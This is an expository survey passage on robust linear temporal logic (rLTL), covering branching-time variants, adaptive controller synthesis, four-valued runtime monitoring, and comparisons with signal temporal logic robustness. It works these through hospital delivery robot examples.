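### When the future can branch

An rLTL formula can't express that something remains possible, because it describes a single run. Computation tree logic (CTL) can, because its formulas specify whether a requirement applies on every path from a state or on some path. In robust CTL, an "on every path" formula gets the lowest grade among the paths, and an "on some path" formula gets the highest. "On every path, always p" therefore gets the same grade as model checking gives ⊡p.

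A designer can also require that at every step of every path, some continuation leads to a clear corridor. If the robot can park in the doorway and cannot leave afterwards, this requirement has at most the grade 0001, because no continuation leads to a clear corridor once the robot has parked.

*Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* replaces paths with strategies, so that formulas can describe what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. It also covers a richer version that allows several temporal operators after a single mention of a group, and reports that robustness "comes for free" there too. Zimmermann extends the five grades to probabilistic logics, whose formulas can require a minimum probability instead of covering every run, so one very unlikely run need not decide the result.

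## Building controllers that reach the best available grade

Synthesis constructs a controller that reaches a chosen grade whatever the environment does, whereas model checking grades a finished design. Researchers usually treat synthesis as an infinite game between the system and its environment, and Tabuada and Neider do the same for rLTL.

### A robot, a door and a crowded corridor

The game takes place on a finite graph. Each position in the graph belongs to the system or the environment, and its owner chooses which edge to follow to the next position. Each position is labeled with the atomic propositions that hold there, so an infinite sequence of moves produces an infinite word. The system wins if the formula's grade on this word lies in a set chosen in advance, such as "0011 or better". A strategy gives a player's next move after every history, which is the sequence of positions so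 far.

In the following example, the system is a delivery robot and the environment is the hospital staff. The specification is ⊡q, where q again means that the robot keeps its distance from people. The robot starts in the lobby.

| Position | Who chooses | q holds | Possible next positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lobby | robot | yes | door, corridor |
| door | staff | yes | corridor (they keep it shut), doorway (they open it) |
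| doorway | robot | yes | corridor, empty wing |
| corridor | robot | no | corridor, alcove |
| alcove | robot | yes | corridor |
| empty wing | robot | yes | empty wing |

If the staff keep the door shut, the robot ends up in the crowded corridor. It can step into the alcove but must leave at the next step. Alternating between the two gives the grade 0011, while staying in the corridor forever gives 0001. The highest grade the robot can guarantee from the lobby is therefore 0011.

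### From formula to strategy

For larger graphs and more complicated formulas, Tabuada and Neider's method has four steps:

1. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words whose grade lies in the chosen set. For a formula with n subformulas, a small change to their model checking automaton gives one with 5ⁿ + 5 states.
2. Convert it into a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each observation.
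3. Combine this automaton with the graph. A position in the new game consists of a position in the old one and a state of the automaton.
4. Solve the new game with an existing algorithm, which finds out who can win and computes a winning strategy.

The second step is necessary because the Büchi automaton relies on guesses about the rest of the word, and a controller can't rely on such guesses when the environment's future moves aren't yet fixed.

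This step is also why synthesis takes so much computation. The deterministic automaton can have 2 to the power 5ᶜⁿ states, where c is a constant. For ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q, where n is 5, the bound has 941 digits even if c is only 1. Simple requirements need far fewer states. For example, "⊡q has at least the grade 0011" means □◇q, for which a deterministic automaton with two states is enough.

The whole method takes doubly exponential time in the size of the formula. Tabuada and Neider left open whether a faster method exists. Nayak and colleagues point out that LTL synthesis is a special case that already requires doubly exponential time, so any method must take that long for some formulas.

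For any starting position, the method always determines whether the system can force the grade into the chosen set or the environment can keep it out. The winner needs only finite memory. An engineer can therefore try 1111, then 0111 and so on, until the method returns a controller that software or hardware can implement.

### Settling for 0011

Suppose the robot goes to the door, enters the corridor even if the staff have opened the door, and from then on alternates between the corridor and the alcove. This strategy gets 0011 on every run. No strategy can guarantee a higher grade from the lobby, so the four-step method may well return this one.

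But once the door is open, the robot could drive into the empty wing, stay there and get 1111. Staff who wanted a low grade would never open the door, so the robot's choice in the doorway doesn't affect the worst case, and the method doesn't favor driving in.

Anevlavis and colleagues call the assumption of an antagonistic environment "not very realistic" and say it leads to suboptimal controllers. Hospital staff open doors for their own reasons, not to make the robot come too close to people, and a good controller should take advantage of that.

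### Tracking the best grade still within reach

Nayak and colleagues presented a remedy on a poster in 2021 and developed it in their 2022 paper. They call a strategy adaptive if, after every history, no other strategy secures a higher grade. This includes histories that the strategy would never produce. For example, if somebody carries the robot from the lobby to the alcove, the strategy must still secure the best grade available.

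On a run that starts in the lobby, the best grade the robot can secure is 1111 when it is in the doorway or the empty wing, and 0011 everywhere else. When the staff open the door, the best grade it can secure rises from 0011 to 1111. Nayak and colleagues call opening the door a bad move, from the viewpoint of an opponent who wants a low grade. An adaptive robot responds by driving into the empty wing.

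To compute such a strategy, they build a deterministic automaton and a game for each grade and solve all the games in advance. During operation, the controller runs the automata in parallel. Their states show which grades the system can still guarantee, and the controller follows the winning strategy for the highest of these. If a higher grade becomes possible to guarantee, the controller switches to the strategy for that grade.

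Switching strategies in the middle of a run could in principle make both fail, but here the controller switches only when the grade it can guarantee rises. An adaptive strategy preserves any grade it can secure, so this grade never falls and can rise at most four times. After the last switch, the controller follows one strategy forever. This is enough to win the corresponding game because the outcome depends only on the long run, and the automata have already recorded everything about the past that affects the grade.

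The controller needs this record because the current position alone may not determine the best move. In one of Nayak and colleagues' examples, the environment can reach one position directly or by a detour, and which of two requirements applies depends on the route. After the direct route, the system should move back and forth between two positions, for a grade of 0011. After the detour, it should leave for a third position, for a grade of 1111.

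Every rLTL game has an adaptive strategy. As in ordinary LTL synthesis, computing the strategy takes doubly exponential time, and the strategy may need doubly exponential memory. For a fixed formula, the time to solve the games grows at most as the fifth power of the number of positions. The controller can also report at every step which grade it can secure, which could help whoever supervises the robot. The paper proves these results but reports no implementation or running times.

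An adaptive strategy maximizes the grade of the whole formula, which matters if the formula is an implication. Suppose the specification is ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q and the robot cannot avoid coming too close once, during start-up. As long as the corridor stays clear, the robot can secure only 0111. If somebody then blocks the corridor briefly, the assumption can get at most 0111, and the robot can secure 1111 without behaving any better. The blockage counts as a bad move by the environment, but adapting to it may not benefit anybody.

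### Giving the environment a chance to err

A robot that goes straight from the lobby into the corridor, without trying the door, can also be adaptive. It secures 0011, the best grade available from the lobby, and it would drive into the empty wing if it were ever in the doorway. But it never gives the staff a chance to open the door.

Strongly adaptive strategies have to create such opportunities. Nayak and colleagues describe a run by listing the grades that the strategy secures at first and after each bad move. They compare these lists in dictionary order, with a missing entry ranking below every grade. The robot that tries the door can achieve the list "0011, 1111", while the other can only achieve "0011", so trying the door is better. If a strategy allows several different mistakes, its worst list counts. Lists that are shorter only because the environment stopped making mistakes do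 not count against the strategy.

This ranking ignores how likely each mistake is. Suppose the staff open one door once a year and another every morning. If the first leads to 1111 and the second to 0111, a strongly adaptive robot prefers the first. It would even avoid passing the second door on its way to the first if another route existed, because a mistake there would give it the worse list "0011, 0111". Weighing the two doors sensibly would require probabilities, which these games do not include.

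Some games have no strongly adaptive strategy at all. Nayak and colleagues' counterexample amounts to a small change in the hospital. Suppose the lobby and the area by the door are crowded too, so that q fails in both, and that the robot returns to the lobby whenever it finds the door shut. It then has these options:

- If it keeps trying the door and the staff never open it, the grade is 0000.
- If it gives up and goes into the corridor, the grade is 0011.
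- If the staff open the door at some point, the robot can still get 0111.

An adaptive robot has to give up eventually, because the staff could otherwise keep it waiting forever. But each additional attempt gives the staff another chance to open the door, so no number of attempts is best. A designer could choose a number, but the grades provide no basis for choosing it.

Deciding whether a strongly adaptive strategy exists, and computing one if it does, again takes doubly exponential time. The algorithm uses obliging games, in which the system must meet one condition on every run and always keep a second one achievable. Here, the first condition is that the system gets the best grade it can secure, and the second is that the environment gets a chance to make a bad move.

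We can draw the same conclusion about the lobby from a different definition, which doesn't require listing mistakes. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes best-effort strategies for goals on finite runs. A strategy is not best-effort if another achieves the goal against all the same environment strategies and at least one more. If the goal is to keep a distance at every step, the robot that goes straight into the corridor never succeeds, but the one that tries the door succeeds whenever the staff open it.

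### Adaptive controllers in practice

Two related methods from 2026 do have implementations, although neither uses rLTL's grades. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) considers finite runs and several goals that the system may not be able to achieve together. In its example, a robot should visit five rooms and can take one of two paths. The first certainly leads to Room 1. On the second, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. The second path is better if the number of rooms visited matters more than knowing in advance which ones they will be.

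Once the robot has visited Room 2, it may be able to go on to Rooms 4 and 5 instead of Room 3, for a total of three rooms. A strategy that maximizes only the number of rooms guaranteed at the start need not do this, because on other runs it will visit only two rooms anyway. This is the same weakness as in the hospital doorway. Cao and colleagues remove it by maximizing the number of goals again after each history that the strategy can produce.

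They tested their methods on problems adapted from an annual synthesis competition and solved a large fraction of them within the time limit. Re-optimizing after each history took about as long as optimizing once, and was sometimes faster. Their algorithm starts with the most valuable outcomes and reuses the results for the less valuable ones, so it considers each state of the game at most twice. This suggests that adapting need not take much longer than ordinary synthesis. But their games only require the system to reach a suitable state, which makes them easier to solve than rLTL games, which have long-run conditions.

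Adaptive rLTL strategies also respond only when a higher grade becomes certain. A door that has opened every minute for a year may still stay shut from now on, so the controller cannot guarantee a grade that depends on the door opening again and again. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) lets the controller learn from such past behavior. Its example is a vacuum cleaner that should keep visiting every room, assuming every door keeps opening. If some doors stay shut, it should still keep visiting as many rooms as possible.

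Krishna and colleagues assume that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block them, and that the time between openings has some fixed but unknown limit. This rules out an opponent that shuts each door just as the robot arrives. Before operation, they compute a strategy for every possible set of doors that keep opening, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies. During operation, a monitor for each door estimates how likely that door is to keep opening. At every step, the robot picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on these estimates. They proved that, with probability 1, the robot eventually settles on the best strategy for the doors that do keep opening.

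In theory, finding the right set of doors can take exponentially many steps, but the prototype, Grace, needed no more than a few hundred in any benchmark. It also finished on problems where an existing approach ran out of time. That approach computes a single fixed strategy, and its complexity is doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. A natural next step would be to combine such estimates with rLTL's grades, so that a controller could aim for a grade it is likely, but not certain, to reach.

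### What a group of agents can enforce

The staff in the example form a single opponent, but many systems contain several agents that can work together. In *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩⊡q stands for the highest grade of "always q" that the group A can enforce, whatever the other agents do. In the original hospital example, the robot alone can enforce 0011 from the lobby, but together with the staff it can enforce 1111, since the staff can agree to open the door.

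In the basic version of this logic, finding which grade a group can enforce for "always q" means solving up to four simple games, one for each grade above 0000. Each game takes polynomial time to solve, so model checking does too. The richer version, which allows several temporal operators after each mention of a group, needs doubly exponential time.

The paper applies the richer version to an electricity grid. The utility companies should keep the grid stable if every consumer stays within an agreed limit. If this specification has grade 1111, the companies have a strategy under which finitely many breaches of the limit can lead to only finitely many moments of instability. The authors had not implemented their algorithm by 2023 and suggested extending an existing model checker for multi-agent systems.

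## What a finite execution reveals about the grade

Unlike model checking and synthesis, monitoring doesn't require a model of the system. A monitor is a program that reads an execution step by step and reports what the steps so far determine about a formula. At any point it has read only a finite prefix of the run, whereas rLTL's grades depend on the whole infinite word.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

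LTL has the same problem. The standard solution comes from Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011), and uses three outputs. After each step, the output depends on all the ways in which the run could continue forever:

- true, if every continuation satisfies the formula
- false, if no continuation does
- undecided, written "?", in all other cases

Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor whose only outputs are true and false would be misleading. Suppose nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialization function. The program violates this requirement if something bad happens first, and satisfies it if the call comes first. Until one of these happens, the answer is open, and a monitor with only two outputs would hide this. Once the output is true or false, it never changes.

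Under this scheme, a finite execution can decide only two of the four patterns behind the grades. □p becomes false at the first blocked step but never becomes true, because somebody could still block the corridor later. ◇p becomes true at the first clear step and never becomes false. ◇□p and □◇p stay undecided forever because, whatever has happened so far, the corridor could be clear from now on, which satisfies both, or blocked from now on, which violates both.

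The formula □(p ⇒ ◇q), which requires a grant after every request, has the same defect. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that after any finite beginning, endless requests without a grant would violate the formula and endless grants would satisfy it.

A prefix is ugly if no finite continuation leads to a verdict. Bauer and colleagues count a formula as monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Weak monitorability, which *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) compares with the usual notion, requires only that some prefix is not ugly. For example, the formula □◇p ∨ ○q is true whatever follows if q holds at step 1, but if q fails there, only □◇p is left and no verdict can follow. The formula is therefore weakly monitorable but not monitorable, while □◇p alone is neither.

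*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) extends the three outputs to systems whose parts run concurrently, so that the verdict doesn't depend on the order in which an observer records independent events.

### Four outputs for "always"

For ⊡p, the first clear step rules out 0000, because the corridor has now been clear at least once, and the first blocked step rules out 1111. Once both have occurred, the grades 0111, 0011 and 0001 remain. No finite observation can distinguish between these three, because afterwards the corridor could still stay clear, alternate forever or stay blocked, respectively. In the table, each output has one symbol per bit, with "?" for a bit that is still open.

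| Steps so far | Grades still possible | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | all five | ???? |
| only clear steps | 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001 | ???1 |
| only blocked steps | 0111, 0011, 0001, 0000 | 0??? |
| both kinds | 0111, 0011, 0001 | 0??1 |

A 1,000-step recording with only one blocked step therefore gives the same output, 0??1, as one with only one clear step. The same holds for any episode that ends, including those in which a learning agent trains. Once the corridor has been blocked, the output for ⊡p keeps only one of the distinctions that rLTL adds to LTL, which is whether the corridor has ever been clear.

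### How the rLTL monitor works

*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this table to every rLTL formula. Each output symbol is 0 if the corresponding bit of the grade is 0 on every continuation, 1 if that bit is 1 on every continuation, and "?" otherwise. Since a grade consists of zeros followed by ones, the output consists of zeros, then question marks, then ones. For a formula without implications, the first symbol is the output of the LTL monitor.

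Each of the four bits in a robust LTL monitor's output can change only from "?" to 0 or 1, so the output can change up to four times during a run, whereas an LTL monitor's output changes at most once.

Fifteen outputs have the right form, but only 13 can occur. The missing ones are 0011 and 0001, because no prefix settles either grade for any formula. Mascle and colleagues prove this with two continuations:

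- Suppose no atomic proposition ever holds again after the prefix. The run has then stopped changing, so "from some step on" and "infinitely often" come to the same thing, and bits 2 and 3 are equal. This rules out 0011.
- Suppose the run repeats the prefix forever. Whatever happens once then happens infinitely often, so bits 3 and 4 are equal. This rules out 0001.

A prefix can settle the grade as 0111, but only if the formula contains "release". In the earlier alarm example, the output is permanently 0111 if the alarm is silent at step 0 and someone presses reset at step 1.

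The output alone does not always identify the grades that are still possible, so the reader also needs to know the formula. For ⊡p, the output ???1 leaves four grades open. For ⊡◇p, it leaves only 1111 and 0001, because no word gives that formula the grade 0111 or 0011.

Mascle and colleagues construct the monitor in three steps:

1. For each of the five grades, build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the words with that grade, using Tabuada and Neider's method.
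2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some continuation. If a prefix can lead to such a state, the run can still get that grade.
3. Make the five automata deterministic and combine them into one machine that follows all of them at once. Its current state shows which grades are still possible, and these determine the four symbols of the output.

An algorithm then reduces the machine to the smallest equivalent one, which for ⊡p has four states, one for each row of the table. At each step, the finished monitor only looks up its next state, so it can run on almost any device with enough memory to store it.

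In the worst case, the number of states in an rLTL monitor is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. No construction can avoid this, because LTL monitors have the same worst case and an rLTL monitor contains an LTL monitor in its first bit.

### When a formula counts as monitorable

Mascle and colleagues call an rLTL formula monitorable if there is no prefix after which the output stays ???? however the execution continues, so one settled bit is enough. The formula □◇p is not monitorable in LTL, but ⊡◇p is monitorable in rLTL because its output changes from ???? to ???1 at the first step where p holds.

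An LTL monitor can also reach a verdict when an rLTL monitor cannot, though the example is artificial. In LTL, the formula (□p ∧ ◇¬p) ⇒ (□p ∧ ◇¬◇p) is always true because its assumption contradicts itself, so an LTL monitor can output "true" before the run begins. In rLTL, suppose the corridor has already been both blocked and clear. If it is blocked from now on, both sides have the grade 0001 and the implication has 1111. If it is clear from now on, the assumption has the grade 0111 and the guarantee has 0000, so the implication has 0000. Both outcomes always remain possible, so the output stays at ????.

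Negation can also make a monitorable rLTL formula unmonitorable, which cannot happen in LTL. For example, ⊡◇p is monitorable but ¬⊡◇p is not, because negation turns every grade below 1111 into 1111 and so discards the only bit that a prefix could determine.

### Experiments on 97 formulas

Mascle and colleagues tested their program, rLTL-mon, on the 97 LTL formulas for common specification patterns that Bauer and colleagues had used to test their own monitors. They read each formula as an rLTL formula, built a monitor for it, and compared that monitor with the one from Bauer and colleagues' LTL tool.

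| | LTL | rLTL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitorable formulas | 54 | 97 |
| States in the largest monitor | 6 | 8 |
| Construction time, for the 54 formulas monitorable in both | about 0.1 s | about 2.6 s |

For 76 of the 97 formulas, the rLTL monitor has more possible outputs than the LTL monitor. Mascle and colleagues conclude that the results strongly favor rLTL.

The increase from 54 to 97 is less impressive than it looks. In the detailed results, the rLTL monitor has just two possible outputs for each of the 43 formulas that only rLTL can monitor. Many of these formulas have the request-and-grant form. For ⊡(p ⇒ ◇q), we can work out that the output starts at ???? and becomes ???1 at the first step that has no request or has a grant. A system that never grants anything therefore reaches ???1 at the first step without a request, so the output gives almost no information about whether the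 system works, even though the formula is monitorable by definition.

The gain is more useful for 33 of the other 54 formulas. For most of these 33, the rLTL monitor has four outputs and the LTL monitor has two. Several are "always" requirements, for which the extra outputs show whether the required condition has held at least once. For the remaining 21 formulas, both monitors have the same number of outputs.

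Monitoring with rLTL adds modest overhead. For the 54 formulas that are monitorable in both logics, the rLTL monitor has about 1.5 times as many states as the LTL monitor on average. The slowest rLTL construction took just over nine minutes, compared with under three seconds for the LTL tool, but an engineer has to build each monitor only once. rLTL-mon was faster for two formulas, taking 24 seconds on one of them, compared with 285 for the LTL tool. The times also reflect differences between the programs, which use different methods and libraries, and Mascle and colleagues attribute part of the usual gap to starting Java for every formula.

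### When a partial verdict helps

Mascle and colleagues illustrate the benefit of rLTL monitoring with a drone that should always fly stably. The drone takes off in strong wind and is unstable at first, so an LTL monitor outputs "false" at the first step and never changes its output. An rLTL monitor outputs 0???, then 0??1 once the drone is stable. An operator who has started countermeasures can see from this change that the drone has recovered at least briefly.

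After that, the output never changes. If the drone starts spinning a second later and spins until it crashes, the output is still 0??1. An operator could restart the monitor every minute, so that it outputs 0??? again if the drone is unstable throughout the new minute. But then someone has to choose the interval, and rLTL was designed to avoid making users supply numbers.

We learn even less from the monitor about the specification that motivated rLTL, ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q. By the definitions, it can only ever settle bit 4, which becomes 1 when the robot first keeps its distance, whatever the state of the corridor. The other three bits stay open because the corridor and the robot could still do anything in the long run.

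Recall the two robots in the corridor with a trolley at step 0 only. After each step, the outputs are:

| Formula | Robot that errs at step 0 only | Robot that never keeps its distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| □p ⇒ □q in LTL | true from step 0 on | true from step 0 on |
| ⊡p ⇒ ⊡q in rLTL | ????, then ???1 from step 1 on | ???? at every step |
| ⊡q in rLTL | 0???, then 0??1 from step 1 on | 0??? at every step |

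The rLTL monitor outputs ???? forever on the dangerous robot's run, even though the formula counts as monitorable. It doesn't classify the robot as correct, but it can't report a violation either, because a robot that has never kept its distance might start to do so at the next step.

Monitoring the assumption and the guarantee separately is more informative. If the first bit for ⊡q becomes 0 while the first bit for ⊡p is still open, the robot came too close before anyone blocked the corridor. The monitor for the implication cannot report this, and neither can the LTL monitor for □p ⇒ □q, because a later blockage would still make the LTL formula true.

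### Treating the last step as the end

A monitor can output more if its verdicts can be provisional. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the undecided verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false". In RV-LTL, an undecided formula is "possibly true" if it would be true were the run to end now, and "possibly false" otherwise.

Amjad and colleagues object that answers of "possibly true" and "possibly false" can be arbitrary. Their example is a light that flashes on and off forever and is required to be on infinitely often. The answer is "possibly true" if the observer stops at a step when the light is on and "possibly false" if it is off, although the light keeps flashing in the same way.

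The same problem would affect a version of rLTL that applied the four patterns unchanged to finite runs. On such a run, ◇□p and □◇p both mean that the corridor is clear at the last step, so bits 2 and 3 would always agree and the grade 0011 would never occur. A corridor blocked for 999 steps and clear at the last one would get 0111, while one clear for 999 steps and blocked at the last would get 0001.

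Mascle and colleagues suggest guessing instead that the run will repeat its most recent steps forever. If the corridor has been blocked but is clear now, repeating the last step gives 0111. If it has been clear but has just become blocked, the result depends on how many steps the monitor repeats. Repeating the last step gives 0001, and repeating the last two gives 0011. They left this idea and a combination of rLTL with RV-LTL for future work, and nobody seems to have published a finite version of rLTL since. Amjad and colleagues define three-valued LTL by building up the meaning of a formula from its parts, and mention that their method may also apply to rLTL.

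### Predicting the long run from statistics

An observer can draw conclusions about the middle grades if it has some information about how the system produces its runs. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The monitor observes the current state but isn't given the number of states or the transition probabilities. It needs only a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition.

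Fischer's monitor uses the states and transitions it has seen, and their frequencies, to build the chain that makes the run so far most likely. With probability 1, a run of a finite chain ends up in a set of states that it can't leave and visits each of them infinitely often. Once it is in such a set, the estimated chain therefore satisfies any LTL formula with probability 0 or 1, and the monitor outputs "false" or "true" accordingly. For example, if the corridor is clear in every state of the final set, the monitor predicts "true" for ◇□p.

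The monitor also outputs a confidence level, which compares how well this chain fits the observations with how well any chain giving the opposite answer could. This requires the lower bound on transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, and the system has left a state 1,000 times without taking a particular transition, the chance of this happening when that transition is possible is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Fischer proved that, with probability 1, the prediction eventually becomes correct and the confidence then grows without limit.

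Fischer does not discuss rLTL, but the method applies to any LTL formula, and each bit of a grade is the truth value of such a formula. Four such monitors could therefore predict the grade of ⊡p, distinguishing between 0111, 0011 and 0001. The prediction would depend on the assumption that the probabilities never change. If a hospital corridor is busier in winter than in summer, a monitor with data only from summer could predict the wrong grade with high confidence.

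## Robustness measured on real-valued signals

A robot's sensors measure distances and speeds, but rLTL can use these numbers only after someone has converted them into true-or-false statements. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, works with the numbers directly. Its formulas describe signals, such as the robot's distance d from the nearest person, which assign one or more real numbers to each moment. STL replaces atomic propositions with predicates of the form f ≥ 0, where f is a function of the signal's current values, so "at least 1 metre away" becomes d − 1 ≥ 0.

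The temporal operators can also have time limits. For example, □[0,60](d − 1 ≥ 0) requires the robot to stay at least 1 metre away for the next 60 seconds. As in LTL, a signal either satisfies such a formula or violates it, but it also has a signal robustness, a real number that gives the margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula.

### Computing the margin

Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined this number for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), adapted it to STL. The rules are:

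| Formula | Signal robustness at time t |
| --- | --- |
| f ≥ 0 | the value of f at time t |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with the opposite sign |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| □[a,b]φ | the smallest value of φ between t + a and t + b |
| ◇[a,b]φ | the largest value of φ between t + a and t + b |

If a robot is d = 1.4, 1.2 and 3 metres away at three successive moments, the margins of d − 1 ≥ 0 are 0.4, 0.2 and 2. "Always at least 1 metre away" then has the value 0.2, the smallest margin, and "eventually at least 1 metre away" has the value 2, the largest.

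These are the LTL rules with real numbers in place of truth values. Donzé and Maler show this by first writing true as +1 and false as −1. To get the real-valued version, they then only have to change the values of the predicates.

### What the sign and the size prove

Fainekos and Pappas define the distance between two signals as the largest difference between them at any moment. A signal's robustness degree is its distance from the boundary of the set of signals that satisfy a formula, positive if the signal is inside the set and negative if it is outside. A disturbance that stays below this distance at every moment does not change whether the signal satisfies the formula.

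Since this set is usually too complicated to compute, the rules in the table estimate the distance instead. Fainekos and Pappas proved that the size of the estimate never exceeds the true distance. A positive value therefore proves that the signal satisfies the formula, a negative value proves that it doesn't, and zero is inconclusive. If the value is 0.2 and the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres, the robot did stay at least 1 metre away. Fainekos and Pappas use the same idea to draw conclusions about the signal between samples, provided that it can't change by more than the margin in that time.

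The estimate can understate the true distance. In one example, a signal stays at 0, and the formula requires it always to be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two ranges together cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true distance is 2. The estimate instead measures the distance from 0 to the nearest end of each range and takes the larger result. Both distances are 1, so the estimate is 1. The estimate is exact if the signal satisfies the formula and the formula uses only "and", "always" and negations of atomic propositions.

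### Robustness in time

A margin in metres does not measure timing. Donzé and Maler compare three signals that must become positive within a given period. One is positive for much of the period, another has a single short spike, and the third becomes positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same maximum, so they have the same robustness, but a slight delay would make the third violate the formula.

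Their time robustness measures how much the timing could change without changing the verdict. For an atomic proposition p, it is the length of time for which p keeps its current truth value, counted as positive if p is true and negative if p is false. The forward version measures this time after the current moment, and the backward version measures it before. The minimum and maximum rules apply as before. Suppose a corridor must be clear for the first 10 seconds and stays clear until second 13. The forward time robustness is 3 seconds, because the blockage could start up to 3 seconds earlier without violating the requirement.

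Anevlavis and colleagues consider this notion close to rLTL, since it measures the time a formula needs to change its truth value. It also works on true-or-false statements. The two can still disagree. When "always p" fails, it follows from the definition that time robustness is minus the length of the longest blockage:

| Corridor | Time robustness | rLTL grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| blocked for ten seconds, then clear forever | −10 | 0111 |
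| blocked every other second, forever | −1 | 0011 |
| blocked forever | −∞ | 0000 |

Time robustness ranks the second corridor above the first, the reverse of rLTL's ranking. Time robustness is probably the better guide for a robot that can wait one second but not ten.

*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that the 2010 paper did not analyse the properties of time robustness further or use it to design controllers. Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026), in *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, adapt the idea to logs of timestamped events. In their example, a response must come between 10 and 20 time units after a request, so responses after 11, 17 and 15 units have margins of 1, 3 and 5. Only time limits produce finite values in this version, so □p without a time limit can only have the value +∞ or −∞. For this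 formula, it therefore distinguishes no more cases than LTL, while rLTL distinguishes five grades.

### Three traces in two orders

Suppose a robot must always stay at least 1 metre from people. If d is its distance in metres from the nearest person, the specification is □(d − 1 ≥ 0), and the atomic proposition for rLTL is d − 1 ≥ 0.

| Trace | Distance from the nearest person | Signal robustness | rLTL grade |
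| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.9 m once, then 3 m forever | −0.1 | 0111 |
| Y | 0.9 m forever | −0.1 | 0000 |
| Z | 0 m once, then 3 m forever | −1 | 0111 |

Signal robustness ranks Y above Z because the robot never comes closer than 0.9 metres in Y, whereas rLTL ranks Z above Y because Z's violation ends. Neither measure distinguishes all three traces. Signal robustness gives X and Y the same value, although X's violation lasts a moment and Y's lasts forever. rLTL gives X and Z the same value, although the robot touches somebody in Z.

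The right order depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to prevent collisions, Z is clearly the worst trace. If it is meant to keep patients from feeling crowded, a robot that stands slightly too close all day may be worse than one that brushes past somebody once.

Signal robustness also shows how far a designer would have to relax the requirement. *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026) states that loosening a formula by ε raises its robustness by ε. With a limit of 0.8 metres instead of 1, X and Y would have a robustness of +0.1 and Z would still have −0.8. The rLTL grades of the original formula do not show that such a small change would be enough for Y to satisfy the requirement.

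Small sensor errors can also change an rLTL grade sharply while barely changing signal robustness. According to *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026), signal robustness is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the signal. For our requirement, the multiple is 1. If a robot stays 0.999 metres away forever in one run and exactly 1 metre away forever in another, its signal robustness is only 0.001 higher in the second run, but its rLTL grade jumps from 0000 to 1111. An engineer should therefore be wary of an rLTL grade when the signal stays near the threshold.

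### Units, scales and averages

Signal robustness derives its degrees from the signal's values, while rLTL derives them from how true and false alternate over time. If every predicate had a margin of either +1 or −1, signal robustness would have only two values, like LTL, but rLTL would still have five. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* cites rLTL's need for only true-or-false propositions as an advantage, because other values are "often hard to determine in real-life applications".

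Even where natural numerical measurements exist, their units can affect the result. Suppose a robot is 0.5 metres too close to somebody and 1 km/h too fast. The margins are −0.5 and −1, so the speed determines the robustness of the two requirements together. With speed in metres per second, its margin is about −0.28, so the distance determines the robustness instead. Rewriting a predicate can also change the robustness. The predicate d² − 1 ≥ 0 is true at the same distances as d − 1 ≥ 0, but using it changes the robustness of Y from −0.1 to −0.19. The rLTL grades stay the same in both cases.

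Margins can be meaningfully subtracted or averaged over many runs, but grades can't, because the step from 0111 to 0011 has no size. However, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn that maximizing expected robustness may favour a policy that does very well on a few runs but often violates the specification. For instance, a policy with a robustness of +1 on 40% of runs and −0.3 on the rest has a higher average (0.22) than a policy that always gets +0.1, although it violates the specification on 60% of runs.

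### What STL does with a broken assumption

STL defines "if φ then ψ" as "not φ, or ψ", as LTL does. If the assumption φ has robustness A and the guarantee ψ has robustness B, the implication's robustness is the larger of −A and B.

Suppose the specification assumes that the corridor always has at least 2 metres of free width. A trolley briefly reduces the width from 3 metres to 1.5, so A is −0.5. The robot touches somebody throughout the run, so B is −1. The value of the implication is the larger of 0.5 and −1, which is 0.5, so under STL the robot satisfies its specification by a margin of half a metre. If the trolley had blocked the corridor completely, A would be −2 and the value of the implication would be 2, so a worse violation of the assumption gives the specification a higher value.

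This is correct as a statement about distance, because the corridor would have to be at least half a metre wider before the implication could fail, but it does not help an engineer who wants the robot to behave reasonably around a trolley. In rLTL, the implication has the grade 0000, as in the earlier trolley example.

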